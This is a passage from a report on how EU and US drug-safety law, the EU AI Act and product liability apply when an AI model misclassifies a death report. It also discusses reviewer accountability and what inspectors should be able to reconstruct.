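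From 12 February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) tightened the rules for outsourcing safety work to contractors. Contracts must now describe each party's role, any exchange of safety data, and the arrangements for audits and inspections, and the contractor must agree to be audited and inspected. The company must audit its contractors, taking into account the risk of the work. Regulators may inspect contractors even if the contract does not mention inspections. Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup* that EMA and the national agencies have since added this point to their inspection guideline.

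A contractor also needs the company's written consent before it passes a safety task to someone else. It is less clear whether this applies to the vendor, because the regulation does not mention AI. If the contractor licensed the model and ran it on its own computers, it could argue it had only bought a tool. If it sent each email to the vendor's servers and got a seriousness decision back, the vendor would look much more like a subcontractor. A company can avoid the argument by requiring consent in both cases.

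A software vendor has no reporting duty under the US rule, which covers the authorisation holder and the manufacturers, packers and distributors named on the medicine's label. Those manufacturers, packers and distributors can meet their duty by passing serious reports to the authorisation holder within five days. The vendor answers mainly to its customer, under a contract that may cap its liability. CIOMS recommends regular audits of vendors. The contract should also require the vendor to announce updates, preserve old versions and hand over its records, because the customer may be unable to explain a decision without them.

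The American reporting rule places no separate duty on the reviewer who clicked "approve". Their employer can discipline them, and national law may impose further penalties if someone deliberately falsifies a record. But the reviewer's name is probably the only one attached to the decision, so an internal inquiry is likely to start with them.

### What binds and what only advises

Most documents that directly discuss AI in drug safety have no legal force, while the binding reporting rules contain little or nothing about AI.

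| Text | Status | What it adds in the case of the missed death |
|---|---|---|
| EU implementing regulation of 2012, as amended in 2025 | Binding | Quality system, qualified person, contracts, audits and records |
| US reporting rule (21 CFR 314.80) | Binding | The 15-day deadline, written procedures and records |
| EU good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) modules | Official guidance on meeting the legal duties | How to run, audit and document the safety system |
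| FDA draft guidance on AI, January 2025 | Non-binding | Seven steps for showing that a model is credible |
| EMA reflection paper on AI, September 2024 | Non-binding | The company validates, monitors and documents the model |
| FDA and EMA principles, January 2026 | Voluntary | Ten general principles for AI across a medicine's life |
| CIOMS report, December 2025 | Expert consensus | Detailed advice on oversight and version records |

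The GVP modules apply to companies, national regulators and EMA itself, according to EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*. They use "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for advice on how to meet them. The first module, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, repeats the legal definition of a pharmacovigilance system, which depends on the tasks the system fulfils. A model that performs one of those tasks is therefore part of the system, even though the module dates from 2012 and was not written with language models in mind.

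Some modules do not yet reflect the amended regulation. Regulators planned to revise several in 2026, according to an EMA meeting summary, and EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* lists the modules on the master file, audits and case reporting among them. Until EMA finishes the revisions, an inspector has to read each module alongside the regulation, which prevails if they differ.

The FDA's draft guidance will not bind companies even once it is final. It excludes drug discovery and uses of AI that only make operations more efficient. A company would have a weak case for excluding email sorting on efficiency grounds, because a wrong label can delay a safety report. The first three of the draft's seven steps, described earlier, are to define the question, define the context of use and rate the risk. In the other four, the company plans how to show that the model is credible for this use, carries out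 the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate.

The company in the example could have completed all seven steps and still defined the context of use wrongly. If it had described the reviewer as an independent check, it would have rated the model's influence as modest. A reviewer who approves labels in eleven seconds provides little independent evidence, so in practice the model was deciding alone.

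CIOMS reports that EMA's reflection paper allows a more flexible approach to modelling in drug safety than in some other fields, for example when software scores the severity of reports. But the company still has to mitigate the risks of every model it uses. This flexibility covers how a company develops and deploys a model, so it does not excuse a late report.

Staff from regulators helped to write the CIOMS report, and Durand says that 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft. She also notes that the views are the authors' own and may not represent their institutions' policies. A company that follows the report can show that it took expert advice, but it cannot claim that EMA or the FDA has approved its system.

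None of these texts sets a point at which a company may stop reviewing cases. Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, suggests that one could read CIOMS as accepting twelve months of dependable results, after which people would check only low-confidence output. He adds that nobody has formalised this and that regulators' acceptance will be crucial. Bryant manages AI products at ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software, so he has an interest in less review. Under this approach, nobody would have checked the widow's email, because the model was highly confident about it.

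A company that wants more certainty can discuss its plans with the FDA through the Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which the agency set up in June 2024. In Europe, coordinated guidance on AI in the pharmaceutical sector is under way, according to *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### When the EU AI Act would apply

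The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by risk and applies its detailed human-oversight duties only to high-risk ones. CIOMS says companies will probably need to classify their drug safety systems case by case, with legal advice where appropriate.

A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its use is on the Act's list. On a plain reading, a model that classifies case reports by seriousness meets neither condition. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, but this model sorts reports of past harm and does not determine who gets urgent care.

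Related tools could be high-risk. A chatbot that tells a patient with yellow skin whether to stop the tablet may be a medical device, unlike one that only takes the widow's report. The list of high-risk uses also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, so a company that used AI to score individual reviewers on how many errors they catch might have a high-risk system, even if the model those reviewers were checking was not one.

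The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The company that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An "approve" button beside a score of 97% would be poor evidence that either of them had met these requirements.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect the pharmacovigilance rules, so the company had to report the husband's death within 15 days regardless of how the model is classified.

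### Who could claim compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could make the vendor liable to an injured patient. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A claimant has to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

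The husband died before the model processed his widow's email, so the model did not cause his death. A claim over his death would concern the tablet. A patient who started the tablet later might have a claim over the software if an earlier report would have led to a warning in time.

Proving this would be hard. In the earlier example of a dismissed signal, each month of delay harmed about five people, so a warning delayed by 55 days would come too late for about nine. But each of them would have to show that one more report in June would have changed the label before they fell ill, and that the change would have protected them.

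The directive makes such claims somewhat easier. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the reviewer should have caught the mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the contractor.

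Courts have not yet decided whether a wrong seriousness label counts as a defect under the directive. The drug company cannot use the directive to recover its own losses from the vendor, because those are business losses. It has to rely on the contract instead, and a vendor that has capped its liability at a year's fees may pay very little.

### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that automated systems can create a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

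The reviewer in the example fits this description. Suppose the contractor expects 240 approvals in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. If a careful review takes ten minutes, those cases would take 40 hours. The manager who set the target would have had more influence over the eleven-second approval than the reviewer did.

Blaming the reviewer also misidentifies the fault. If the model mislabels 20 serious cases a month and reviewers catch 60% of these errors, eight get through. A 60% catch rate is within the range found in studies of people checking AI. Dismissing the reviewer who approved the widow's case would not change the model, the target or the expected eight misses a month.

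But if no one were named as responsible, the contractor could blame the vendor, the vendor could blame the widow's wording, and neither would have much reason to pay for a better test set. A company that knows it must answer for every late report does have a reason. That incentive matters because the savings from automation are immediate and easy to count. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the web page of the group behind the report, warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add.

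Holding someone responsible for a system gives them a reason to improve it only if they can change it. CIOMS recommends that a governance body drawn from several departments name an accountable person for each phase of the system's life and approve the system's documentation before launch. A named manager who controls the budget can pay for more tests or slow the queue. The reviewer can do neither, so holding the reviewer responsible for the model's error rate gives nobody a reason to reduce it.

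A qualified person can also be blamed for failures they had little control over, if they sign for systems that the IT department chooses and updates without them. The physician who found the email in August gave the company its best evidence of the fault, but staff who expect harsh blame may keep such discoveries to themselves.

A reviewer can still be at fault, for example by approving a case without opening it despite having ten minutes, the full email and clear training. An investigator should establish what the reviewer could realistically have done before deciding who was responsible.

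### What real oversight requires

CIOMS says that staff should be empowered to challenge a system's output. An inspector can test whether a reviewer has that power in practice.

| What the reviewer needs | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| Authority | Find cases where reviewers overruled the model, and see whether their decisions took effect without a manager's approval. |
| Time | Compare the number of cases per shift with the time a careful review takes. |
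| Information | Open the review screen and see whether it shows the original email as well as the model's label. |
| Training | Ask a reviewer which kinds of report the model tends to get wrong. |
| Records | See whether the log includes the reviewer's changes and reasons, or only the final click. |

Staff need to know more than how to use the screen. CIOMS recommends teaching them how the software works and when its known weaknesses, such as trouble with indirect descriptions of a death, call for a human decision.

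The people who audit the arrangement also need to be independent. Under the amended EU regulation, auditors must have no direct involvement in the work they audit and no responsibility for it, so neither the manager who set the target of 240 cases nor the engineer who tuned the model could audit the review.

### What an inspector should be able to reconstruct

For the widow's email, the company should be able to produce:

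1. The original message, with the time it arrived and the name of whoever received it.
2. The exact text that went into the model, after any translation or removal of names.
3. The model version, instructions and cutoff in use that day, with the label and score.
4. What appeared on the reviewer's screen, when they opened the case, what they changed and when they approved it.
5. The rule that sent the case to this reviewer, and the signed decision that allowed this level of review.
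6. The date when the company sent the report to each regulator, with proof of receipt.
7. How someone found the error, which other cases the company then rechecked, and what it changed.

The second item is easy to overlook. If the widow had written in Portuguese and the translation software had turned "I lost him" into "I lost it", the seriousness model would have received a sentence that didn't mention a death, and retraining that model would not fix the translation error.

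The company also needs records about the model itself. For each version in use, CIOMS recommends documenting the source code, architecture, training and test sets, and test results. Developers need to record only the experiments that affected how the company evaluated or deployed the system. With these records, an inspector could check whether the test set contained any deaths described in everyday language.

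US companies have to keep records of all known adverse events for ten years, including raw data and correspondence. The rule does not specify whether a model's output counts as raw data, so it is safest to keep it. In the EU, companies must keep safety data on a medicine for as long as it is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. A vendor may retire a model long before then, so the company should keep its own copies.

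Storage is a minor obstacle. At 1,000 cases a week, a company would produce about 520,000 records in ten years, which would fit on a single ordinary disk at one megabyte each. Privacy is a better reason for caution. The records contain names and medical details, so the company should limit who can open them.

CIOMS considers the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes a company's safety system, the right place to declare AI components in the EU. The amended regulation requires the company to keep a record there of any major or critical deviation from its procedures until the deviation is resolved, including its impact and how the company is handling it. One misread email might not qualify, but a model that missed deaths for ten weeks certainly should. The company cannot tell which problem it has until it rechecks the other cases.

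According to EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024*, the country where a company keeps its master file helps plan the inspections for medicines authorised through EMA. Taylor reports that the revised guideline lets inspectors decide case by case whether a remote inspection is sufficient, including when important sites are outside the EU. Inspectors can examine a vendor's logs quite well remotely, but it is harder for them to judge whether reviewers feel free to slow down.

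Inspectors have begun to ask about AI. European Drug Safety & AI's *AI in Pharmacovigilance Inspections* (2026), a conference abstract, cites 2025 inspections by EMA and AGES, the Austrian agency, as evidence that regulators are scrutinizing AI in case processing, chatbots, signal work and literature searches. It does not describe what the inspectors found. In April 2026, in a manufacturing matter, the FDA demanded that a person clear every output from an AI agent. This indicates the agency's attitude but sets no rule for case reports.

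CIOMS expects inspections to focus increasingly on AI and says inspectors will need technical knowledge of it. An inspector who is still learning this could pick one late case and ask for the seven items above. If the company needs three weeks and the vendor's help to find out which version of the model processed the email, it probably could not have found the other affected cases quickly either.
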